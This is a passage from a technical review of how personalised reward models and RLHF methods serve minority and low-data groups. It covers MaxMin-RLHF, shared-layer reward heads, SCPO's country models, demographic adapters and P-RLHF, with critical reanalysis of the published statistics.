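Ryan and colleagues also compared methods on real people. On PRISM with the 8-billion-parameter model, PAL, which fits weights over prototypes, reached 54.2%. The best persona-based judge reached 55.2%, GPO 56.5% and VPL 58.2%, with margins of error of 1.2 to 1.8 points. Here a code inferred from comparisons did better than fitted weights, the opposite of the result on simulated users. On Chatbot Arena the margins of error are too wide to rank the methods.

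A pooled reward model beat all of them on PRISM with 64.3%, but it had far more training data because it could also use comparisons that the benchmark's filters had removed. Adding personas to that model lowered its score to 63.1%. None of these studies tests a large language model given examples against well-fitted weights on the same real people at several numbers of labels, so it remains an open question which approach works better for the models companies use today.

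### Coarse types and starting points

*One Adapts to Any* argues that methods with fixed weights are bound to be crude when labels are few. Such a model gets all its information about a person from the context, and a short context cannot distinguish that person from many others, so the model falls back on a coarse type. The personas provide some support for this. Ryan and colleagues had a language model judge whether each persona matched what the user had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the 70-billion-parameter model, 56% of personas matched their own user, but 46% to 47% also matched a random user, so much of what the personas contained must have been true of many people.

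However, fitted weights have the same problem. In Meta Reward Modeling, a newcomer's weights are still close to the shared starting point after a few labels. The shortage of labels causes the problem with either method.

In the earlier example, 90% of people pick answer A with probability 0.8 and the other 10% pick it with probability 0.2. If a newcomer picks B, a choice four times as likely from a minority member, the chance that the newcomer belongs to the minority rises from 10% to 31%. The best prediction for a similar prompt is still A, with a probability of 0.62. After a second B, the chance is 64% and the best prediction becomes B. If the minority made up only 1% of people, the prediction would change to B only after four Bs in a row. Any method that makes the best use of its labels will serve members of the majority well from the start, while members of a small group have to supply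 evidence first.

The two approaches should differ more as labels accumulate. Fitted weights then approach the best mixture that the basis rewards allow. An encoder has no such guarantee, because it can only apply what it learned from the people in its training data, and it may keep assigning an unusual person to a familiar type. In the earlier comparison of VPL with PReF, only PReF kept improving between ten and twenty answers, even though the newcomers had familiar traits, which should have made the test easy for an encoder.

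## What happens as a group's share of the data shrinks

Most experiments described so far gave every person the same number of comparisons or kept the minority at a fixed size. Two teams instead varied the minority's share of the data, using simulated preferences.

### From one pooled model to one model per group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much pooling preference labels hurts a minority group. The team used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences and trained a single reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2, on both groups' labels.

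| Majority users per minority user | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The minority lost 21.6 points when its share fell from a half to a third, but only another 6.8 when it fell further to 9%. A pooled model fits the majority's preferences as soon as there is a majority, so shrinking the minority further adds little harm. The paper's lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward behaves similarly. It contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the group's share, which rises only from 0.80 at a share of 20% to 0.99 at 1%.

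MaxMin-RLHF avoids the bias by training a separate reward model for each group, then uses these to train one language model for everybody. At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward and updates the language model to raise the lowest one, with the usual KL penalty. This objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks arrangements by how well their worst-off member fares.

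The experiments with Tulu 2 don't show how well MaxMin-RLHF serves a small minority, because its reward models were trained on data from 30 users in each group. On one of three datasets, its answers beat those of the original Tulu 2 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. The fairer comparison is with a language model trained on a pooled reward from equal groups, which reached 56.0% and 52.0%. With pooled training at a ratio of 10 to 1, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

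Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a smaller experiment from the same paper, with GPT-2 and film reviews, varying the minority's share of the data. The minority's score under MaxMin-RLHF fell as its share shrank, and it needed about 20% of the data to come close to parity with the majority.

### A shared layer with one head per group

SharedRep-RLHF keeps the second stage of MaxMin-RLHF and changes only the reward models. In MaxMin-RLHF, each group has a linear head that takes the frozen language model's features directly as input. SharedRep-RLHF puts the shared layer B between the features and the heads, and each group's head has only the K weights w_g.

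This does not save parameters when there are only two groups. GPT-2 produces 768 features, so with K = 2 the shared design has 1,540 numbers to fit and two separate heads have 1,536. As the discussion of Lemma 3.3 noted, any benefit of sharing must then come from how the model trains. Suppose a majority member prefers one answer to another, and δ is the difference between their features. A step of plain gradient descent changes B by a multiple of δ w_majᵀ, which changes the minority's reward vector, B w_min, by

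step size × (w_maj · w_min) × δ

Because the groups share adapters, a label from the majority also moves the minority's reward toward the majority's choice. This helps the minority where the groups agree and harms it where they disagree. If both groups start with weights of (0.5, 0.5), a majority label moves the minority's reward as much as a minority label would. At a share of 5%, the minority would begin training with 19 majority labels affecting its reward for each of its own. This effect stops only if the weights separate to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

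### Film reviews and school mathematics

For their main IMDb experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues changed the preferences so that the groups had something in common. The majority wants concise reviews, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% conciseness. GPT-2 is both the language model and the base of the reward models.

On GSM8K, the mathematics problems, both groups give correctness a weight of 20%. The majority gives the other 80% to brevity, while the minority gives it to Socratic, step-by-step elaboration. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generates the answers, and the reward models use GPT-2 Large as their base.

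The two groups' preferences overlap much less on GSM8K than on IMDb. If the traits varied independently and by similar amounts, the correlation between the groups' scores would be about 0.39 on IMDb and 0.06 on GSM8K. Since an elaborate answer is rarely brief, the true correlation on GSM8K is probably negative.

The table gives the average score of the trained language model's answers by the minority's true standards.

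| Minority's share | IMDb, separate heads | IMDb, shared layer | GSM8K, separate heads | GSM8K, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards gives the minority 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K. On IMDb, sharing adapters closes 44% of the gap to that level when the minority makes up 1% of the data. Its lead then narrows from 0.097 to 0.052 as the minority grows, as expected if sharing mainly makes up for missing labels.

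The majority also gained from the shared layer. At a minority share of 1%, its score was 0.693 with the shared layer and 0.445 with separate heads, even though its own head had 99% of the labels to learn from. With separate heads, the language model was probably trained toward an inaccurate estimate of the minority's reward, so its reviews suited neither group. However, the majority's win rate against the model trained on true rewards was higher with separate heads (27% against 21%), despite the much lower average score. This could happen if some reviews were excellent and others very poor.

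These comparisons don't include a pooled model, so it is hard to say how much of the gain depends on giving each group its own head. Conciseness makes up 30% of the minority's score and is all the majority wants, so a pooled model might also have served the minority tolerably.

### The reversal on GSM8K

When the minority made up 15% or 20% of the GSM8K data, it did better with separate heads. Sharing may reduce noise but add some bias. Suppose the minority's separate reward model has squared error v/n_g, where v measures the noise in the labels, and the shared model has a fixed squared error b² because the majority influences it. Sharing is then better only when n_g is below v/b². The small overlap between the groups on GSM8K would make b² large, so separate heads would become better at a smaller minority share. On IMDb, sharing might remain better beyond 20%.

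This account predicts that the minority's score with separate heads should rise steadily with its share. Instead it drops from 0.239 at 1% to 0.137 at 5%, where the minority has five times as many labels. In that same run the majority's score was 0.687, its highest under MaxMin-RLHF at any share. The language model had evidently learned to write the short answers that the majority likes. MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest *estimated* reward, so a wrong estimate of which group was worse off could have turned the training towards the majority. (Such estimates are delicate because each group's scores contain an arbitrary constant, which can change which group comes last. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that their linear form of the reward makes the comparison meaningful.)

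The scores with the shared layer don't fit the explanation either. The majority's influence should weaken as the minority grows, so the minority's score should rise, but it falls from 0.310 to 0.270.

The drop of 0.10 between 1% and 5% gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary for reasons other than the number of labels. The reversal is smaller, at 0.040 and 0.026. Mukherjee and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, and their stated margins of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too narrow to cover such variation. The reversal and the 0.071 lead for sharing at 1% may therefore both be due to chance. A good deal of the much larger lead at 5% comes from one bad run of MaxMin-RLHF. A trade of bias for noise is still a sensible hypothesis, but these five pairs of runs can't confirm it.

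### Shares, labels and training steps

A smaller share also meant fewer labels in these experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues state the total only for a third task, dialogue, where 10,000 comparisons gave the minority 100 labels at 1% and 1,000 at 10%. If they used every training item of the other two datasets once, the minority had roughly these numbers:

| Share | IMDb (25,000 reviews) | GSM8K (7,473 problems) |
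|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 75 |
| 5% | 1,250 | 374 |
| 10% | 2,500 | 747 |
| 15% | – | 1,121 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,495 |

Even the smallest IMDb minority would then have had several times as many labels as the newcomers in most of the experiments on fitted weights. At a 20% share, the minority would have had more than six labels for each of the 768 weights in its separate head. The separate head still did worse, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to be the reason.

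A shortage of training steps is another possible explanation. The IMDb reward models train for five epochs on batches of 512 comparisons. A separate head trained only on 250 comparisons would get five updates, and one with 5,000 comparisons would get 50, while the shared layer would get about 245. On GSM8K the figures would be 6, 72 and 351. If Mukherjee and colleagues trained the separate heads this way, part of the benefit of sharing at 1% comes from longer training, and extra epochs might have produced that part without sharing.

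An experiment could separate the effect of a group's share of the data from the effect of its number of labels by keeping the minority at 200 labels while increasing the majority's from 200 to 20,000. The minority's share would fall from 50% to about 1%. If the model's score on the minority also fell, the majority's added labels would be the likely cause.

### Dialogue, and the choice of K

The dialogue experiment used conversations from Anthropic's HH dataset and a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. Two existing reward models scored each answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. The majority's score weighted helpfulness at 30% and harmlessness at 70%, while the minority's counted only helpfulness.

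At a share of 1%, sharing raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 and its win rate from 33% to 34%. The majority's win rate also rose, from 41% to 43%, but its score fell from −0.119 to −0.329, a drop nearly four times the minority's gain. Both methods are meant to raise the score of the worst-off group, which was the majority in both cases, so sharing made the result worse by that measure. At 10%, the majority's score fell much less, from −0.221 to −0.244.

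Mukherjee and colleagues also varied K. On IMDb, K = 32 gave the highest minority score at shares of both 1% and 20%, but they reported K = 2 because it balanced the groups better and won more often. On GSM8K, K hardly mattered at a share of 5%, and at 10% K = 8 did best, with K = 16 close behind. This weak dependence is unsurprising with only two groups. With K = 1, the only possible weight would be 1, so both groups would have the same reward and the method would become a pooled model. Ten groups and K = 4 would be a harder test, because a basis with fewer elements than groups might not capture a minority's preferences.

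### Negative transfer elsewhere

Wearable robots provide a clearer case of sharing that helps at first and hurts later. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026) studies whether a wearer's preferences in some operating conditions help predict their preferences in another. In simulations, sharing helped when preferences changed smoothly from one condition to the next and caused negative transfer when they didn't. In a study of an elbow device, the average advantage of sharing shrank as the target condition received more labels, and eventually turned negative. This pattern is what we would expect if sharing reduces noise but adds bias, though the sharing here was across conditions rather than groups of people.

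*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues more directly against sharing. It trains a separate reward model for each cluster of comparisons and attributes the improvement to groups no longer interfering with each other. However, the clusters come from the text of the prompts and answers, so a cluster may correspond to a topic rather than to people who share a taste.

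Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a control for negative transfer that such studies could use. Their simulated students choose between answers in six teaching styles. In the control, the researchers shuffle the style names separately for each student, so one student's preferences carry no information about another's. If a sharing method does worse on these data than learning each student's preferences from scratch, the difference is negative transfer. A similar control on IMDb would give the minority a preference unrelated to conciseness.

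### Deciding whom to pool

When the groups are unknown, MaxMin-RLHF finds them by repeating two steps. It assigns each user to the reward model that gives that user's recorded choices the highest probability, then retrains each reward model on the choices of the users assigned to it. With 30 simulated users in each of two groups, every user was in the right group after four rounds.

Small groups are harder to find because the assignment rule ignores group size. Suppose 10 of 1,000 users belong to a minority, and each user labels five prompts on which minority members pick B with probability 0.8 and everyone else picks A with probability 0.8. Even if both reward models are exactly right, about 57 majority members will pick B at least three times. The rule puts them in the minority's group, where they outnumber the nine or so real members by six to one, and retraining then moves the group's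 model towards the majority's preferences. A rule that accounted for the group's 1% share would assign users to it only if they picked B all five times, which would exclude nearly all the majority members but also two thirds of the real members.

A developer could instead fit a reward model to each user first and then cluster the models. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found this unreliable for 30 users with 50 labels each, because the individual models were too inaccurate to compare. Its method, PREC, which refines the groups and their reward models together, produced better clusters. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics*, another account of PREC, reports that a few group-level reward models led to higher total welfare in simulated locomotion than one policy for all users or one per user. Total welfare can rise while a small group loses, so this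 result is weaker evidence of a benefit to minorities than to users in general.

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, offer an explicit rule. Their algorithm pools a user's comparisons with those of other users whose estimated preferences are similar enough, and a threshold γ sets how much difference it tolerates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on the user's loss are

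alone: √d / √λ₁

pooled: √d · (1 + γ√N₁) / √λ₂

Here d is the number of preference dimensions, and N₁ is the number of pooled comparisons from people whose preferences differ. λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much information the data contain about the least-covered dimension, before and after pooling. The 1 in the second bound represents noise, and γ√N₁ represents bias.

By these bounds, pooling is worthwhile if γ is below (√(λ₂/λ₁) − 1)/√N₁. Suppose information grows in proportion to the number of labels, and 10,000 comparisons from somewhat different people are available. The limit on γ is then about 0.09 for a user or group with 100 labels of its own, and about 0.02 for one with 1,000. Data from the same outsiders can therefore be worth including when a group has few labels but not once it has more, whatever explains the GSM8K result.

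This algorithm had the smallest loss in tests on synthetic data and the TL;DR summaries at every data level tested, from 10% to 100% of each user's data, and its advantage was greatest when data were scarce. An extended version can also request labels, as PReF does, on the dimensions that a user's existing comparisons cover worst. In theory, when a few such dimensions are the bottleneck, one label chosen this way can be worth as much as d ordinary ones.

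## Results with real cultural and demographic groups

In the experiments with simulated minorities, researchers decided what each group wanted. Members of real groups, such as the people of one country, also disagree with each other, so a developer has to find out how well group membership predicts a person's preferences. Most of the evidence comes from PRISM, whose participants rated answers in conversations they started. *Drift* (2025) points out that each participant contributes at most 50 instances, too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. Pooling participants by country yields hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

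### Reward models for seven countries

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained one reward model each for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, which they treat as the majority, and countries with too few participants. Each country's model starts as a copy of a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, so the countries share a starting point but nothing afterwards. The method, SCPO, uses the global model's scores in two steps:

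1. Filtering. The global model computes the probability that the participant's chosen answer y⁺ beats the rejected answer y⁻. SCPO drops the comparison unless this probability is below a threshold τ. At τ = 0.5, only comparisons on which the global model disagrees with the participant remain.
2. Weighting. SCPO multiplies the loss on each remaining comparison by min( e^((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))/β), 1 ), where r is the global model's score and β is usually about 1.

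SCPO's filter favors strong disagreements, but its weighting favors mild ones. When a Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese at an advanced age, the global model gave the chosen answer −1.5 and the rejected one 4.75. The filter keeps this comparison because the disagreement is strong, but the comparison then gets a weight of only 0.002, while a disagreement of half a point would get 0.61. SCPO therefore learns mostly from mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues argue that strong ones are more likely to be errors, and their most extreme examples include an answer that ends in stray program code. However, the weighting formula can't distinguish an error from a strongly held minority view, so it also gives little weight to the preferences on which a country differs most from the rest.

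The paper tests two global models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, fine-tuned with LoRA. It does not state how many comparisons came from each country, but its accuracy figures imply test sets of 122 to 462 comparisons. Since 15% of each country's participants went into the test set, there were perhaps 700 training comparisons for Mexico and 2,600 for Chile.

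The table shows average accuracy across the seven countries with the OpenAssistant model. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Use of the country's comparisons | All test comparisons | Those where the country disagrees with the global model | Those where it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all of them | 62.1% | 27.4% | 86.5% |
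| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% | 35.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% | 91.5% |
| SCPO (both steps) | 62.7% | 40.6% | 78.1% |
| SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% | 87.6% |

With filtering alone, every training example contradicts the global model, so the reward model learns to reverse the global model's judgements even where the country shares them. Weighting corrects much of this error. SCPO scores 13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning where the country disagrees with the global model and 8 points lower where it agrees.

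The tuned version raises τ to 0.7, which readmits at full weight the comparisons on which the global model mildly agrees with the participant. Its results are within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning in every column. The filter's choice of comparisons does seem to matter, because SCPO's selection reached 63.7% and a random selection of the same size reached 60.3%.

Oh and colleagues also claim that SCPO is up to 280% more data-efficient, since it trains on only a third to a half of the comparisons. But the filter uses a person's choice between the answers to decide whether to drop a comparison, so every comparison must be labeled first. Filtering saves training time but doesn't address the shortage of labels in low-data groups.

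With Tülu 3, country data barely helped. The unmodified model was 62.6% accurate, ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.9%, and SCPO scored 61.4% with both steps and 63.0% with weighting alone.

The results look better on a second test, GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. SCPO raised the average similarity between the reward model's scores and a country's real answers from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, while GPO reached 83.3. However, Oh and colleagues averaged over four countries that they chose because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. The comparison also omits ordinary fine-tuning, so the improvement may come from the countries' labels rather than SCPO's way of using them.

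### What a small test set can show

If a reward model predicts 70% of 50 test comparisons correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 points. The 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, from 57% to 83%. With 1,000 comparisons, it would still extend almost 3 points either way. The next table applies this calculation to SCPO with the OpenAssistant model, before tuning.

| Country | Test comparisons | 95% margin for one accuracy figure | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCPO | Difference in correct predictions |
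|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | ±4.4 | 60.0% | 61.1% | +5 |
| South Africa | 281 | ±5.7 | 61.8% | 60.4% | −4 |
| New Zealand | 359 | ±5.0 | 62.6% | 61.9% | −2 |
| Australia | 411 | ±4.7 | 59.9% | 59.2% | −3 |
| Mexico | 122 | ±8.7 | 60.9% | 67.7% | +8 |
| Israel | 284 | ±5.7 | 66.0% | 64.3% | −5 |
| Canada | 346 | ±5.1 | 63.6% | 64.5% | +3 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points is the result for Mexico, where it amounts to eight comparisons. Across all seven countries, SCPO predicted about two more of the 2,265 comparisons correctly than ordinary fine-tuning did. The tuned version of SCPO predicted about 23 more, a gain of 1 point. Even that gain is probably too high, because the paper describes only a training set and a test set, so Oh and colleagues seem to have chosen the settings using the test comparisons.

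Both models face the same comparisons, so what matters is where their predictions differ. For Mexico, the published figures imply that SCPO corrected at least 12 of ordinary fine-tuning's errors and introduced at least 4 new ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, and Mexico is the most favourable of seven countries. (The paper's margin of 1.8 points for Mexico covers only the variation between three training runs.)

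The 122 comparisons also come from few people. A country with 30 participants would have only four or five in the test set, and a participant who rates four answers to one prompt supplies up to six comparisons. One person with unusual tastes can therefore affect many comparisons, so the true uncertainty is larger than these calculations suggest. As τ rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, Mexico's accuracy was 63.1%, 68.9%, 64.8% and 58.2%, which looks more like noise than an effect of the threshold. Oh and colleagues nevertheless interpret some differences of this kind. For example, New Zealand did best with unusually even weights, and they suggest that strong weighting removes useful information there. The method's lead over ordinary fine-tuning in New Zealand was two comparisons.

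Suppose two reward models predict different winners on 20% of comparisons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy, a developer would need about 1,700 labelled test comparisons, which is impossible for a group that has only 50 labels to train on. When both models predict the same winner, the label doesn't help show which is more accurate, so the developer can run them on unlabelled pairs and ask the group to label only those where the predictions differ. About 350 labels would then be enough to tell which model is better, though not how accurate either one is.

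### Steering with 50 samples

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, used much less data, but they adapted language models directly, without training a reward model. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They run the language model on 50 inputs, each with and without a written comment from a given perspective, and average the change in the features. Adding this average to the model's internal state steers its later answers towards that perspective.

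Using up to 150 samples worked no better than using 50. The comments already describe the perspective in words, so the samples probably only have to average out variation in the model's responses to the comments. Fifty comparisons without comments would contain much less information.

On GlobalOpinionQA, steering reduced the distance between the models' answers and the survey responses from 0.345 to 0.291 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.414 to 0.289 for Gemma 2, but language models had written the comments for this test. The evidence from human experts comes from legal tasks and is mixed. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 16.1 to 16.9 on Llama and from 12.6 to 17.8 on Gemma for detecting misinformation with legal consequences. For detecting hate speech under various legal and platform definitions, it rose from 15.3 to 30.4 on Llama but fell from 36.8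 to 21.4 on Gemma. Putting three examples in the prompt did better than steering on both models. The improvement is therefore less consistent than claimed in the abstract, and none of these tasks tests whether members of a small group prefer the steered model's answers.

### What a demographic label predicts

An adapter for each demographic group is useful only if members of the group want similar things. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this on 147,297 ratings of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. The 2,614 annotators, all in the United States, supplied between about 40 and 350 ratings each, depending on the task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA and the kind of prediction head that reward models use. One version received only the text, while others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and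 education, or just an arbitrary identification number.

For annotators in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little, and each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID number alone. For new annotators, demographics made almost no difference.

The small gain for known annotators had little to do with demographics. It went mainly to people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, while people with common combinations gained little or nothing. The model had used the descriptions to identify individual annotators. An adapter for each demographic group would probably have the same problem on these tasks, because the adapter for a group small enough to identify one person would learn that person's preferences rather than a group's.

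*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) found a similarly weak connection on PRISM. The study trained one pooled reward model, a LoRA adapter on Qwen 2.5 7B, and estimated an offset and a slope for each participant to convert the model's score into a rating from 0 to 100. The offset reflects how generous a person's ratings are overall, and the slope reflects how strongly those ratings respond to the score. Of six attributes, including age, region and political orientation, only gender was reliably related to the offset or the slope, and it explained just 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

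This result, however, concerns how people use a rating scale, which is different from which answers they prefer. Raj's personal calibration reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% but did not change accuracy on comparisons, because offsets cancel in a comparison and a positive slope never changes which answer scores higher.

His way of handling people with few ratings would also suit small groups. Each person's estimate is a blend of their own fit and the average, with the weight on their own fit equal to

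ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is here the true variance between people and V is the sampling variance of that person's fit. If V is four times τ², the person's own fit gets a weight of 0.2. A developer could shrink a group's weights w_g towards the average in the same way, so that a group with five labels would stay close to the pooled model and a group with 500 would not.

A weak difference between groups helps prediction only a little. Suppose 62% of one group and 38% of another favour answer A to answer B, and everyone picks their favourite with probability 0.8. A then wins 57% of the first group's comparisons and 43% of the second's, so even with unlimited data, an adapter for each group would predict only 57% of choices correctly. A model fitted perfectly to each person's taste would predict 80%. Starting from even odds that a person favours A, learning that they belong to the first group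 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, while seeing them pick A once multiplies the odds by 4. The group's adapter is therefore a reasonable starting point for a newcomer with no labels, but a single relevant comparison is more informative.

Some topics probably divide groups more than others. According to earlier studies cited by Orlikowski and colleagues, annotators' backgrounds matter most when a text concerns their own identity, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic content. A group adapter might help on such topics even if average accuracy doesn't visibly change. None of the data used by Orlikowski and colleagues compares countries.

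*CommunityBench* (2026) reports a more favorable result for groups. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on many communities' preferences simulated individuals more accurately than a model given only demographic descriptions in its prompt. So data from a group are more useful than a description of it, but this comparison does not show that group data can replace an individual's own labels.

To measure how much of the disagreement lies within groups, researchers need many people to judge the same answers, which is rare in PRISM. Community Alignment, the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is much better suited to this because it has 2,582 prompts each labelled by at least ten people.

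### Groups defined by behaviour

Developers can also group people by how they rate. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025) did this in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, using 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which help-seekers rated the replies they received from one to five. For their analysis, they defined the minority as people who gave a four or five at most 60% of the time, a group that accounts for 18.6% of the conversations. The training method itself finds clusters much as MaxMin-RLHF does, with a LoRA model for each. They report better predictions of satisfaction, particularly for underrepresented users.

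The minority may consist largely of strict raters, though. They gave high ratings to 44% of emotional replies, such as reassurance, and 33% of more practical ones, compared with 94% and 91% for the majority. Both groups thus rated emotional replies higher on average. They differ most in how high they rate replies overall, and that difference cancels when two replies are compared. The test set is also small, with about 130 conversations, of which about 24 would belong to the minority.

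### One adapter per annotator

If most disagreement lies within groups, the natural alternative is to adapt the model to each annotator, but each may have only a dozen labels. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) generates the adapters with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, instead of training them separately. The hypernetwork takes an annotator's ID and a layer number and returns both matrices of a rank-2 LoRA adapter. It is trained on all annotators' labels while the base model stays frozen. If the hypernetwork's output layers are linear, as their names suggest, each generated matrix is a weighted sum of shared matrices plus a constant, much like the mixtures of adapters described earlier.

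For 819 annotators, separate adapters would need about 540 million parameters, while the hypernetwork needs 5.9 million. For six annotators, separate adapters need fewer parameters than the hypernetwork, 4.0 million compared with 5.3 million.

Accuracy varied by dataset. The table gives the F1 score averaged over annotators, so that annotators who gave many labels don't dominate. The pooled model learned from majority labels. AART, an earlier method, adds a learned vector for each annotator to the representation of the text.

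| Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Pooled model | AART | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 334 | 160 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| Irony | 74 | 191 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 53.2 |
| Toxicity | 819 | 14 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 73.8 |

The toxicity result is the most encouraging for people with little data, because the model had only about seven of each person's 14 labels to train on. It is also more reliable than any figure for one small group, because it averages over hundreds of annotators. But on irony, the hypernetwork did worse than the pooled model, even though the annotators had many more labels. The hypernetwork also can't produce an adapter for someone outside the training data. Ignatev and colleagues suggest borrowing the adapter of the most similar known annotator, possibly identified by demographics, but Orlikowski and colleagues' results give little reason to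 expect that to work.

The best test with real people involves language models rather than reward models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries back after two years to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was trained on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third combined this pooled data with a learned vector for each participant, which was a weighted mixture of shared vectors. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

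After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. On a 100-point scale, pooled training raised the rating by 4.3 points over the ordinary model, and adding the individual vectors raised it by another 1.5. Models prompted with only a demographic description did worst, averaging 52, compared with 59 when the description also summarised the person's preferences and 65 for the individually tuned model. Part of the difference comes from length, since the prompted models wrote shorter answers and participants tended to prefer longer ones.

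The consistency of participants' own answers also suggests how accurate a reward model could be. When participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The average rank correlation was 0.57, which means that about 78% of pairs came out in the same order, ignoring ties. If a similar limit applies to the original PRISM comparisons, a perfect model of each person would also score about 78%. Raj's pooled model scored 64% for people outside its training data, which would leave about 14 points for group and individual adapters to gain.

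## Whether small groups get equally accurate reward models

A personalised reward model can gain several points of average accuracy while its predictions for people with rare preferences stay as poor as before. Zhao and colleagues checked for this problem in PersonalLLM and DSP, where they could compute how common each simulated user's preferences are. They trained every reward model as a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Qwen3-4B.

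### Accuracy for rare and common preferences

The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model predicted correctly. The minority consists of the 15 PersonalLLM users with the lowest support rates and the three DSP user types that each make up 5% of users.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
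| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| P-RLHF with a fairness penalty | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| P-RLHF with reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

GPO and VPL infer a person's preferences from examples. P-RLHF, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a vector for each user and puts it before the prompt, so the same network can score an answer differently for different people. Its original training loss also includes a term for a generic user, which helps the model keep what people have in common.

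GPO's accuracy for the minority is 34%, while guessing would give 50%. With 300 comparisons, that is more than five standard errors below guessing. Reversing all its predictions would raise its minority accuracy to 66%, so GPO has learned something about what distinguishes the answers, but it predicts the majority's preferences for people who tend to have the opposite ones. VPL, at 50.33%, is no better than guessing for the minority.

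On DSP, a model can fall below 50% accuracy by scoring answers by how popular their style is. Each comparison pairs an answer in the user's preferred style with one in another of the five styles, picked at random. For someone who likes literary answers, the rejected answer is in one of the two popular styles half the time, and this model would get all those comparisons wrong. It would get half of the rest right by chance, for an accuracy of 25%. The pooled model, GPO and VPL all score between 30% and 34%, so GPO and VPL hardly seem to use the information they have about the user.

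P-RLHF clearly does use it, but is still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, by 19 points on PersonalLLM and 9 on DSP. Most of this gap seems to come from training one model on everyone, rather than from rare preferences being harder to predict. When Zhao and colleagues continued training P-RLHF on the minority's comparisons alone, its minority accuracy rose to 86.67% on PersonalLLM and 82.73% on DSP, close to or above the original model's accuracy for the majority.

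In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with far more data. They used 333,000 PersonalLLM comparisons from eight simulated users, each based on a different reward model. The majority vote of the eight matched one user's choices only 33% of the time. For that user, a pooled model failed, a separate model worked well, and P-RLHF succeeded only partly. If the comparisons were split equally, each user had about 2,000 times as many labels as a user in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, so a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation.

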